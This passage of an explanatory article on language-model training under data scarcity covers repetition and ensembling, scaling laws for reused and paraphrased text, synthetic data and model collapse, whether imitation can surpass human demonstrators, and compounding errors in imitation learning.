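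They also tried repetition and ensembles on a larger existing model, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, training it further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, while a single copy trained on 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2 per cent. The researchers count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data, but ensembling accounts for only part of it. Smaller batches and repeated epochs had already raised a single copy from 30.6 to 35.8 per cent, and the run on 73 billion tokens used the original settings. Strong weight decay, which helped greatly in training from scratch, did not help here.

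Xu and colleagues added another form of regularisation in June 2026. Their model trains on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden, and predicts the next token both times. With some of the context missing, it can't rely on recognising a particular passage. Adding this to strong weight decay helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text, but each training step took more computation.

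### What small experiments can show about the largest models

In the main Stanford experiments, a model with 300 million parameters was trained on 200 million distinct tokens, or 0.7 per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters and 30 trillion tokens would have 30 per parameter, and overfitting is a much smaller danger at that ratio. Kim and colleagues chose the low ratio deliberately, to simulate a future in which compute has grown much faster than the supply of text, so their savings don't show what the largest developers could gain today.

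It is also unclear how overfitting changes with scale. In the simple formula by Lovelace and colleagues, the penalty depends only on the ratio of parameters to distinct tokens, so multiplying both by 10,000 leaves it unchanged. In the version with four constants, the same increase makes the penalty about 90 times as large at the usual weight decay, but slightly smaller with strong weight decay. All of these formulas fit the small runs well, so we can't determine from those runs which one would hold at the frontier. Lovelace and colleagues say they cannot confirm their exponents at that scale.

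Kim and colleagues have some evidence that their savings persist with more data. They repeated the comparison with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and the losses of all three recipes fell at nearly the same rate towards nearly the same floor, between 1.89 and 1.96. If the rates and floors are really equal, the saving is the same at every scale. But 30 trillion tokens is almost 19,000 times the largest amount they tested.

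Another difference is that large developers such as Microsoft repeat only some of their sources. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) at Apple studied this case in more than 2,000 training runs that mixed a small body of text, such as 50 million tokens of German, with practically unlimited English. The best results came from repeating the scarce text up to 15 to 20 times, because the fresh English acted as a kind of regularisation. For a model with 539 million parameters, that meant a mixture with only 1.9 per cent German. Larger models overfitted sooner but reached a lower loss before overfitting.

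In the Apple experiments, repeating a small set of the very best pages many times worked less well in a long run than using a broader selection. After 30 billion training tokens, the best mixture using the top 1 per cent of pages had a loss of 2.80, while a selection from the top 10 per cent had reached 2.33. A developer who plans a longer run should therefore accept somewhat weaker pages.

These models had at most 805 million parameters, so the figure of 15 to 20 repeats may not hold for larger models either. The more general results are safer to rely on. Several groups, using different text and training methods, found that repetition helps up to a point, that larger models reach that point sooner, and that stronger regularisation delays it.

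### Why a small fall in loss can still matter

On the 2022 fit, doubling the training text from 10 trillion tokens lowers the loss by 0.017. That is less than 1 per cent of the total loss, but most of the total is E, which no model can remove. For a model with 500 billion parameters, the loss at 10 trillion tokens is 0.137 above E, and the doubling removes 12 per cent of that excess. The loss is also an average per token, so small differences add up over a long answer. Over 1,000 tokens, this reduction multiplies the probability that the model gives to the whole passage by about 16 million.

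Individual predictions can also change a lot when the average loss changes little. When Xu and colleagues hid random tokens during training, the loss of their largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, fell from 3.347 to 3.317. On 6.6 per cent of tokens the new model's loss was lower by at least 1, and on 5.4 per cent it was higher by at least 1. The model also gained 10.2 percentage points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and 2.2 points on SciQ, a set of science questions. It improved on six of the eight measures, and the BoolQ gain was unusually large.

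A lower loss does not guarantee better results on every test. When Lovelace and colleagues trained models on 500 million distinct tokens, the effective-data settings gave lower perplexity than the Chinchilla settings at both compute budgets, but slightly worse average results across 19 language tests.

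## Can machine-written text make up for the shortage?

A developer who runs short of human-written text can have a model write more text. Researchers call the result synthetic data. The term covers rewriting existing documents, imitating a stronger model, and generating answers and keeping those that pass a check. All three can supply almost any number of tokens, but it is less clear whether those tokens contain anything the model could not have learned from the human text.

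### Where new information comes from

When a model turns an encyclopedia article into questions and answers, the facts still come from the person who wrote the article. The new form may make them easier to learn. The questions and answers may also contain things the model picked up in its own training, including mistakes.

A model trained to imitate a stronger one gets its information from what the stronger model learned. For example, researchers train very small models on TinyStories, a collection of 470 million tokens of simple children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The stories give the small models information that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 already had. A developer who already has the strongest model can't use this method, because there is no stronger model to imitate.

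When a program checks the answers, the new information comes from the check. If one answer in eight passes, finding out that a particular answer passed provides log₂ 8, or three bits, of information. Without a check, a model learns nothing on average from its own answers. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, show this in one line, where p(y) is the probability the model gives to answer y and ∇ is the change with respect to its parameters:

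Σ p(y) ∇ ln p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

The left side is the average push that training gives to the parameters. Rare answers come up less often than common ones, but each gives a stronger push. The pushes cancel because the probabilities always add up to one.

An imperfect checker can help a lot. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 200 are right, and a checker passes all of those and 80 of the wrong ones. The share of right answers rises from 20 to 71 per cent. But if the checker always misses the same kinds of mistake, running it again won't remove the 80 wrong answers, and the model will learn them as if they were correct. This fits a 2025 result by Yi and colleagues, cited by Sumit and colleagues, that an outside checker brings early gains that level off or reverse unless it is perfectly reliable.

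### How rare cases disappear

The best-known warning about machine-written text concerns model collapse, a gradual loss of quality when each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish an early stage, in which models lose the rare cases, from a late stage, in which their output varies much less and has little resemblance to the original text.

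If one in 100 documents mentions a rare disease, a model that learns the frequencies perfectly will mention it in each new document with a probability of 1 per cent. If the model writes 100 documents, the chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A model trained only on those documents would then have no examples of the disease and couldn't write about it, so the loss is permanent. If the disease survives one generation, it can still vanish in a later one. The chance that it has vanished is about 73 per cent after five generations and 84 per cent after ten. Common topics last longer, but the same process eventually removes all but one of them.

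This happens even though the model in the example makes no errors. Real models do make errors, because they can't represent every pattern and their training doesn't find the best possible parameters. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which can speed up the loss. It discards the least likely tokens, such as those in the last 5 per cent of the probability, so a rare continuation can disappear in a single generation.

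Shumailov and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The model reached a perplexity of 34 on held-out articles. They then had it write a replacement for the whole training set, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when they kept none of the original text, but the models became only slightly worse when they kept a random 10 per cent of it in every generation.

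The example with 100 documents shows why a little original text helps so much. If a developer adds ten randomly chosen originals to each generation's training set, the document about the disease has a 10 per cent chance of being among them, so information about the disease can return after it has vanished.

### Adding to human text instead of replacing it

Developers have little reason to throw away their human text when they add machine-written text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared training each new model on the previous model's output alone with training it on that output together with the original text and the output of all earlier models. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories. The loss rose from generation to generation when they replaced the earlier data, and stayed level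 or fell when they kept it.

They also worked out the mathematics for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. Each generation adds some random noise to the data. If new data replace old, all of that noise goes into the next model, and the error after n generations is n times the error of the first. If data accumulate, the output of generation i makes up only 1/i of the training set. Its noise shrinks by the same factor, and its contribution to the squared error shrinks by 1/i². The error is then the first generation's error multiplied by

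1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

After ten generations this comes to 1.55, compared with 10 under replacement. It never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, for any number of generations. A larger training set alone does not limit the error, which still rose without bound, though more slowly, when the researchers discarded the original data but let the machine-made set grow just as fast.

The language experiments used tiny models, and the "real" text was also machine-written. Accumulation worked less well for one type of image model, whose error kept rising slowly and whose pictures of faces lost details such as glasses. But later work supports the main result. In 2025, *Collapse or Thrive* confirmed that full replacement leads to collapse in three settings, including language model fine-tuning. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) proved for a simplified language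 model that collapse is unavoidable with machine-written text alone, and estimated how much of it a mixture can safely contain.

Other results look far more alarming. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues of "strong model collapse", in which training data that is as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic can stop a model from improving. Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, ranging from any rise in error to an error that grows without limit. Two groups looked at the same graph, in which the error doubled over five generations and then levelled off, and only one called it collapse.

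Even 0.1 per cent of synthetic data can stop progress while leaving only a small error, as a simple average shows. Suppose 99.9 per cent of measurements are right on average and the rest are too high by 10. The overall average will be too high by 0.01, and collecting more measurements from the same mixture will never correct it. Whether the remaining error matters depends on how wrong the synthetic data are as well as how much of the mixture they make up.

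King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) describes a study in *Physical Review Letters* of a family of simple statistical models. These models always collapse when trained repeatedly on only their own output, but adding a single data point from outside prevents this, however much machine-made data surrounds it. The researchers have not yet tested this on large neural networks. Avoiding total collapse is also a much lower standard than matching a model trained on human text.

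Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic scenarios mostly depend on deleting old data, which developers don't do, but that losing rare cases is a real danger.

### Changing how models learn from their own text

Some researchers try to make training more resistant to collapse. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) noticed in *ForTIFAI*, later published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, that a model gives unusually high probabilities to text it wrote itself. Their remedy, truncated cross-entropy, excludes from the loss any token the model already gives a probability above 0.9. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, reported that the method lets models tolerate a proportion of synthetic data more than 2.3 times as high as they otherwise could.

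The figure of 2.3 counts rounds of training. At each stage, the researchers had the newest model rewrite all the earlier text, then added a fresh portion of human text. They tested whether a model with 1 billion parameters could tell true from false continuations of passages in the first portion, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Accuracy fell below 75 per cent between the first and second rewriting with the ordinary loss, and after about three rewritings with the new loss. The paper's own conclusion gives the improvement as 1.7-fold. After five rounds on Wikipedia text, the average score across three tests was 61.1 per cent with the new loss and 59.4 per cent without it, so the method delays the damage but doesn't prevent it.

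A stable accuracy score can also hide a different kind of damage. In November 2026, Sumit and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on its own answers, and repeated this five times. Its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test barely moved, from 57.3 to 56.7 per cent. But the entropy of its generated answers fell by 60 per cent in four rounds, meaning it had become much more certain of what to write. On the 20 per cent of test questions it was most confident about, accuracy dropped from 87 to 80 per cent.

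The equation above predicts no such drift, so the researchers looked for places where their procedure departed from it. They found that training twice on each answer caused most of the drift and top-p sampling caused the rest. In a single run without either, entropy stayed flat. Truncated cross-entropy kept the model's overall confidence at about the right level, but did not make it better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

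In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that filtering a model's output to keep only the text it is confident about can prevent collapse under certain assumptions. But when Sumit and colleagues kept the half of the answers the model was more confident in, overconfidence got worse, although they tried this only once. A model's confidence adds no outside information, so filtering by it can't catch mistakes the model is sure of.

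### How much a rewritten token is worth

Avoiding collapse is only the minimum. A developer also needs to know how much fresh text the synthetic text can replace. In July 2026, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, proposed a compute-data scaling law that answers this for two ways of stretching a fixed body of text: repeating it and paraphrasing it. They extended the Chinchilla law:

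L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + η × D′)^β

D is the number of fresh tokens and D′ the number of derived tokens, meaning those that come from repeating or paraphrasing the fresh ones. The new factor η (eta) is the value of a derived token. At η = 1 it is worth as much as a fresh token, and at η = 0 it is worth nothing. Its value falls as the developer adds more derived text:

η = (R*/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R*))

Here r is D′/D, the amount of derived text relative to fresh text. R* is a ceiling. If R* is 4, then no amount of derived text can be worth more than four times the fresh text it came from. Muennighoff and colleagues had used the same curve for repetition with a single R* for all models. Qin and colleagues found that the ceiling depends on the number of parameters and on the fresh tokens per parameter:

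R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ

They fitted the constants to runs with 14 million to 600 million parameters. For repetition, ln K is 10.93, ρ is −0.42 and σ is −0.41. For paraphrasing, the values are 30.50, −1.52 and −1.30. The negative exponents mean that both methods lose value as models and training sets grow, and paraphrasing loses it much faster. With 20 fresh tokens per parameter, the constants give these values:

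| Parameters | Value of a token in one repeat | Ceiling for repeats | Value of a token in one paraphrase | Ceiling for paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.96 | 13.6 | 0.99 | 35 |
| 100 million | 0.94 | 8.3 | 0.94 | 7.4 |
| 600 million | 0.88 | 4.0 | 0.54 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 0.72 | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

A model with 600 million parameters trained on 12 billion fresh tokens would have a loss of about 2.71. Another 12 billion fresh tokens would lower the loss by 0.18, a second pass over the original tokens would lower it by 0.17, and adding one paraphrase of each document would lower it by 0.12. Unlimited paraphrasing would lower it no more than about 8.6 billion additional fresh tokens would.

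The last row of the table is much less certain, because a model with 7 billion parameters is 12 times as large as any in the experiments. When the researchers fitted the law only to their two smallest sizes and predicted the others, the typical error was about 8 per cent of the loss, which is more than the gain from a second pass in the example above. Like the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, the law can't represent harm from repetition.

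The choice of rewriter may also matter. A single model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote all the paraphrases, in formats such as questions and tables. It was larger than every model trained on them, so the smallest models may have benefited partly by imitating a stronger one. A better rewriter might keep paraphrases useful for larger models. Qin and colleagues cite earlier studies with more favourable results. In one, rewriting web pages made pretraining about three times as fast. In another, a mixture with about 30 per cent rewritten text made it five to ten times as fast. Those figures measure how quickly a model reaches a given loss, whereas R* limits how much a model can ever learn from a fixed body of text.

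### What developers do

Developers disagree on how much synthetic text to use in pretraining. It made up nearly half of the training set for Arcee AI's Trinity Large, while Microsoft tried to keep it out of MAI-Thinking-1 altogether. These choices don't show how much synthetic text helps, because that requires comparing models trained with and without it.

In a small experiment described in its Kimi K2 report, Moonshot compared repeating knowledge-rich text with rewriting it. It trained an early version of the model on the same text in three ways and tested each result on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Ten passes over the original text gave an accuracy of about 24 per cent. Ten passes over a single rewriting gave 27 per cent, and one pass over each of ten different rewritings gave 29 per cent. For the full training run, Moonshot rewrote each source at most twice.

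This gain may not contradict the extrapolation that paraphrasing is nearly worthless above 7 billion parameters, even though Kimi K2 has about a trillion. Moonshot measured recall of particular facts, while Qin and colleagues measured average loss on ordinary web text. Seeing a fact in ten different wordings could help a model answer a question about it without making much difference to its predictions elsewhere.

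## Can a model that imitates people become better than the people it imitates?

If the writers' abilities set a ceiling on what a model can learn, repeating or rewriting their text will not raise the model above it. A good argument for such a ceiling is that the model with the lowest loss reproduces people's mistakes along with everything else. Suppose 40 per cent of writers get a sum right and the rest all make the same mistake. A model that matches those proportions has an average loss of 0.67, while one that gives the right answer a probability of 99 per cent has a loss of 2.77, so the model that is better at arithmetic is worse at predicting the text. Adding more text and parameters only makes the model imitate the writers more closely.

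*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* (Nardo, 2022) rejects the argument that a model trained to predict human text will know only what people know. According to that argument, nobody knows the genome of the next pandemic virus, so the genome doesn't appear in any text, and a model can predict all the text without knowing it.

### What a perfect copy can achieve

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned the question into one that mathematics can answer. They imagine k demonstrators, where demonstrator i responds to a prompt x with answer y with probability fᵢ(y|x). If the training text draws on all of them equally, a model that imitates perfectly learns their average:

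f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

A reward measures how good each answer is, and R(f) is the average reward that f (the model or a demonstrator) earns on a set of test prompts. The model "transcends" its demonstrators if its R is higher than the best demonstrator's.

A perfect copy never does. Its expected reward multiplies each answer's reward by the answer's probability and adds up the results, so averaging the probabilities also averages the rewards:

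R(f̄) = (1/k) Σ R(fᵢ) ≤ max R(fᵢ)

If three demonstrators score 50, 60 and 70, a model that imitates all three scores 60, their average. This holds however large the model is and however much text it trains on. But the proof makes two assumptions that need not hold in practice: that the model draws its answers with exactly the probabilities it learned, and that every demonstrator is equally likely to answer every prompt.

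### Turning the copy into a vote

Developers can make a model give its more likely answers more often by lowering a setting called the temperature, τ. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always gives its most probable answer.

A person might answer each question correctly 60 per cent of the time and give each of four wrong answers 10 per cent of the time. A model that copies this person perfectly is right 60 per cent of the time at a sampling temperature of 1, 90 per cent at 0.5 and 99.7 per cent at 0.25. At the two lower temperatures it beats the person without anyone marking its answers, because the person's mistakes are spread across several answers and the right answer is the most common one.

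Now suppose the person knows the answers to 60 per cent of the questions and has a fixed misconception, shared by everyone else, about each of the others. The copy is then right 60 per cent of the time at every temperature. Lowering the temperature can even make a model less accurate. In the example of the sum, where 60 per cent of writers make the same mistake, it reduces the model's accuracy from 40 per cent to zero.

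Zhang and colleagues proved that a model sampled at a low enough temperature outperforms the best demonstrator if and only if a model that always chooses the most probable answer does. Choosing the most probable answer in effect lets the demonstrators vote on each question. The paper's formula for temperature differs slightly from the usual one, but both lead to the most probable answer as the temperature falls.

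The vote can also combine people with different strengths. If three demonstrators each know a different third of the questions and guess among ten possible answers on the rest, each is right 40 per cent of the time. On any question, their average gives the right answer a probability of 40 per cent and each wrong answer less than 7 per cent, so a model that always picks the most probable answer answers every question correctly.

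### A test with chess games

Chess suits this kind of test because players have ratings. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on games from a collection of about a billion played on Lichess, a free chess server. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. Each game was a string of characters, and the models learned to predict the next character. They were not given a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers rated the models by having them play 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a chess engine. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

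At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. That is a large improvement on the players in the first model's training data, because a player rated 450 to 500 points above an opponent would normally score more than 90 per cent. At a temperature of 1, the models did not surpass the players in their training data, as the proof predicts. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them at any temperature.

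Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. In 100 games by the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also chose the engine's top-ranked move 29.6 per cent of the time, up from 22.6 per cent. These results fit the idea that weak players do reasonably well until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

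Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, players' moves varied less when the rating cap was higher. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes random slips, but a player rated 1500 doesn't play like one rated 2000 who makes random slips, perhaps because most players at 1500 still make the same mistakes.

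That explanation agrees with the theory, but it rests on three models, and the diversity measure leaves out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat. Both successful models also levelled off near 1500, so the limit might partly come from using a small model that isn't shown the board. The researchers note that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

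### Combining what different people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this voting effect "skill denoising" and describes two other ways to surpass every demonstrator, "skill selection" and "skill generalization". The researchers tested all three by training existing language models on paragraphs written by simulated experts, who each drew on their own knowledge of an artificial world. The people, places and things in that world were invented, so the models could not have learned facts about them beforehand.

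In the denoising experiment, each of 100 experts knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and had false beliefs about the others. After training, GPT-2, a small model from OpenAI, completed more than 80 per cent of the facts correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. When it sampled answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20 per cent. The most probable answer can be correct even when far fewer than half of the experts know it, provided the others' wrong answers are sufficiently scattered.

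Skill selection depends on people writing more about the subjects they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90 per cent of the time and about medicine 50 per cent, and the reverse is true of a doctor. Each scores 70 per cent on an even mix of questions. If the lawyer writes 80 per cent of the text about law and the doctor writes the rest, a model that imitates this text perfectly is right about law 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 per cent of the time. If the doctor writes 80 per cent of the text about medicine, the model scores 82 per cent there too. It beats both of them overall, even at a temperature of 1, but is still worse than the lawyer at law and the doctor at medicine.

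The researchers tested this by dividing the facts into 5,000 areas of expertise and giving each expert correct knowledge of 1 or 10 per cent of the facts. The model's accuracy was almost perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. It fell when they wrote more about other subjects. Selection could, in principle, overcome a misconception that most people share, if the few who know better write most of the text about it.

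Skill generalization concerns questions that no single expert can answer. One expert might know which company an inventor founded, and another might know where that company has its head office, but nobody knows which city the inventor's company is based in. Abreu and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on the separate facts and on 80,000 combined facts that a single expert could have known. The model then correctly answered 34 per cent of the questions that required knowledge from two experts, compared with 20 per cent for a simple guessing method. Rewording the training paragraphs raised the model's score to 37 per cent.

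Accuracy rose above 60 per cent when the model wrote out the intermediate fact before answering. The model could already recall nearly all the separate facts, so the difficulty was in combining them. Writing down the company's name replaces a question nobody can answer with two answerable ones.

These experiments used short, regular sentences and a world in which the researchers decided who knew what. Real writers often write a lot about things they don't understand. Abreu and colleagues also leave out what they call "skill discovery", which means developing abilities not found in any of the demonstrators' knowledge.

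### When predicting is harder than writing

The methods so far start from a copy of what people do and improve on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, challenges the ceiling argument in a different way in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), arguing that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. He gives the example of a list in which each line contains the product of two prime numbers, followed by the two primes. A person could write "8,633, 89, 97" by choosing 89 and 97 and multiplying them. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to find its factors to predict the rest of the line.

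A model that can factorise the numbers gets a lower loss. If it guesses evenly among the 25 primes below 100, its loss on the first factor is 3.2. If it can factorise, and the list always gives the smaller prime first, that loss can be close to zero. Predicting the list as well as possible therefore requires factorisation, which for large numbers is much harder than the multiplication the writer used.

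The results section of a scientific paper poses the same problem. Its writers learned the outcome by running the experiment, whereas a predictor has to work it out from the methods. Nardo adds that some text records the output of machines. Predicting games between chess engines as well as possible requires superhuman chess skill, even if a person typed up the games. Writers also draw on the world around them and on facts they know before they write them down, but the ceiling argument accounts only for their ability.

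Training can reward an ability without producing it. Yudkowsky concedes that GPT won't factorise products of large primes. One reader of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* saw no reason to expect that existing designs, with realistic amounts of text and computation, would ever predict well enough for the argument to matter. But the post doesn't depend on their doing so. Yudkowsky told another critic that it was a response to the inference from "trained on human text" to "limited to human ability". I think he is right that this inference fails, and several of the post's critics agree.

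The post's stronger claims are less secure. It calls the prediction task "harder than being an actual human", but the human brain arguably has an unlimited prediction task too. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* explains the theory of predictive coding, according to which the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. Nobody does this perfectly, and we can infer little about how clever a particular person is from the difficulty of the task. Another reader pointed out that thinking of GPT as an imitator is often a better way to predict its answers. For example, it may fail to program an unusual variant of an algorithm because people have rarely written anything similar.

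### Playing weaker than it can

Yudkowsky also compares the model to an actress playing a character prone to mistakes. If she can predict which mistakes the character would make, she may know better herself. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea with Maia-2, a chess model that predicts the move a human player with a given rating would make. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blundered when set to a low rating but found the best move when set to a high one.

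The researchers first checked whether the model still detected important features of the position at low rating settings. They trained simple classifiers to identify 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the numbers that Maia-2 computes internally. The classifiers were right about 96 per cent of the time, with almost no difference between rating settings.

They then retrained only the final layer, which turns those internal numbers into a move. With the rating set below 1200, the share of best moves on positions outside the training set rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. The final layer holds 8.2 per cent of the model's parameters, so most of what the model needed for the better move was already there when it blundered. This supports the comparison with the actress, at least for chess.

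The improvement does not show that Maia-2 had learned more than its best demonstrators knew. The model could already find all of these moves at its highest rating setting, and the researchers had used a chess engine to identify the positions where those moves were best. They also trained a separate final layer for each concept, and much of the improvement disappeared when they used a layer on positions involving other concepts. Imitating weak players can hide what a model has learned from strong ones, and some further training may be needed to bring it out.

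### Knowledge that nobody has written down

A model can also learn patterns that played no part in producing its data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off. A learner with unlimited computation could just apply the rules. A learner with less does better by studying the shapes that emerge, such as "gliders" that travel across the grid, although they are not part of the rules. The paper also cites AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at board games from the rules alone. In mathematics and games, then, a learner can get new knowledge by computation, without new facts. However, AlphaZero could check its play by winning or losing, and plain imitation provides no such test.

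Researchers disagree about whether a model trained by imitation could develop a whole new field. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, proposes training a model on text with all linear algebra removed, then giving it linear algebra textbooks to read. Byrnes predicts that the model could not build on them, because its parameters stay fixed while it reads and it has only a limited number of layers for making sense of concepts that depend on one another. Others reply that the model could write itself explanations and use them as stepping stones, as the model in Abreu and colleagues' experiment did with intermediate facts.

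Nobody has run that experiment, but a similar one is becoming possible. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. Researchers could test whether such a model can master and extend a later field, such as information theory, which dates from 1948. Instructing a modern model to ignore everything after 1930 is not a reliable substitute.

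For empirical science, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, offer a way to calculate what new ideas cost. A discovery is a true statement that the training data do not contain. The data may make some unseen statements plausible without settling whether they are true. If γ is the average chance that a plausible new statement from the model is true, then

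expected discoveries / expected falsehoods = γ / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.5, the model produces one falsehood for every discovery, and at γ = 0.1 it produces nine. Generating more statements yields more discoveries, but the ratio stays the same.

Models can discover facts that were missing from their training data. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with particular properties and changes to DNA sequences, and some proposals exactly matched targets from data newer than the models' knowledge cutoffs. The models found more of these targets when a larger share of the facts in their training data appeared only once, which is a sign that many related facts remain unseen.

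Imitation can produce a model that makes fewer careless mistakes than any of the people it imitates, knows more subjects and connects facts that nobody had connected. The model may even propose something new and true. But it can't correct a mistake that runs through all the relevant text, or establish a fact that doesn't follow from anything people have written. Telling true proposals from false ones also takes something beyond imitation, such as an experiment, a proof checker or a game to win. Models have helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, but frontier models also learn from reward, so such results don't show what imitation could do alone.

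## Why can copying good answers still produce a poor model?

A perfect copy of a demonstrator would score as well as the demonstrator, but real copies are imperfect, and a small flaw can matter a lot when a model writes hundreds of tokens. In training, the model predicts each token from text the demonstrator wrote, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes. The demonstrator may never have shown how to continue after such mistakes.

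### How small errors add up

Suppose a learner copies a driver who makes H steering decisions on a trip. In the situations the driver meets, the learner chooses wrongly with probability ε (epsilon). If each mistake affected only one decision, the learner would make Hε wrong decisions per trip on average. With 100 decisions and an error rate of 0.001, that is 0.1 wrong decisions per trip.

But a mistake may take the learner off the road, where the driver never went. If it can't get back, the mistake costs all the remaining steps, which on average is half the trip. The expected loss is then roughly

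H × ε × H/2 = H²ε/2

or 5 steps, 50 times as much. Doubling the length of the trip makes the loss about four times as large.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a learner trained this way, with error rate ε on the demonstrator's states, can lose up to H²ε more than the demonstrator over H steps. On some problems, its loss does grow with the square of H. The same can happen with text. If a model has to write A and B alternately and looks only at the previous letter, one mistake makes every later letter wrong until another mistake corrects it. At an error rate of 0.001, a formula the paper takes from Kääriäinen gives an average of 4.7 wrong letters in a sequence of 100.

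### Asking the demonstrator for corrections

More demonstrations of good driving may not help, because they contain no examples of getting back on the road. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a method that collects such examples. The learner first copies the demonstrator's runs. It then acts on its own, and the demonstrator gives the right action for each situation the learner reached. The researchers add these corrections to the earlier examples, retrain the learner on everything, and repeat.

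A learner with an error rate of ε in the situations its own actions lead to loses at most uHε, where u is the largest loss one mistake can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the driver could always limit the damage to two steps, the loss in the example would be at most 0.2 steps. If even the driver couldn't recover, u could be as large as H, and asking for corrections would bring no improvement.

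Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. More laps by a human expert did not improve ordinary copying, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of corrections. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The ordinary copy often got stuck against obstacles, and more demonstrations did not teach it to get free. In a handwriting test, where the program used its guess at one letter to help read the next, DAgger brought a smaller gain, raising accuracy from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent.

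### When copying is enough

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) challenged the view that copying from fixed examples is inherently worse than asking for corrections. The H²ε limit takes the error rate as given, whereas they worked out how small the error becomes after training on n demonstrations with the logarithmic loss that language models use.

Over a whole demonstration, this loss adds up to −ln of the demonstration's probability. A learner with a low loss therefore has a good chance of reproducing an entire answer. Until it first departs from the demonstrator, it is also in exactly the situations that the demonstrator has shown. It can lose at most R, the range of possible total scores, multiplied by the chance that it departs at all. For a demonstrator who always responds in the same way, Foster and colleagues proved that

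shortfall ≤ 8R × ln(2M/δ) / n

where M is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and the limit holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If scores run from 0 to 1, and the learner has a million policies and 10,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most 0.014 with 95 per cent probability. H does not appear in the formula, so the limit is the same for answers of 100 or 10,000 tokens. On the driving trip, where every step earns a point, R equals H and the limit grows in proportion to H instead of its square.

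The proof assumes that some setting of the student's parameters would reproduce the teacher's behaviour. To keep M from growing with H, the student must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Under these conditions, no method of asking for corrections does better in the worst case. The student needs more examples when demonstrators vary their answers, but asking for corrections still has no worst-case advantage.

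Asking for help can still be useful on particular problems. Foster and colleagues constructed a two-step problem in which the demonstrator's first action is very hard to copy, but a mistake is easy to correct at the second step. A learner that can ask for help doesn't need to learn to copy the first action.
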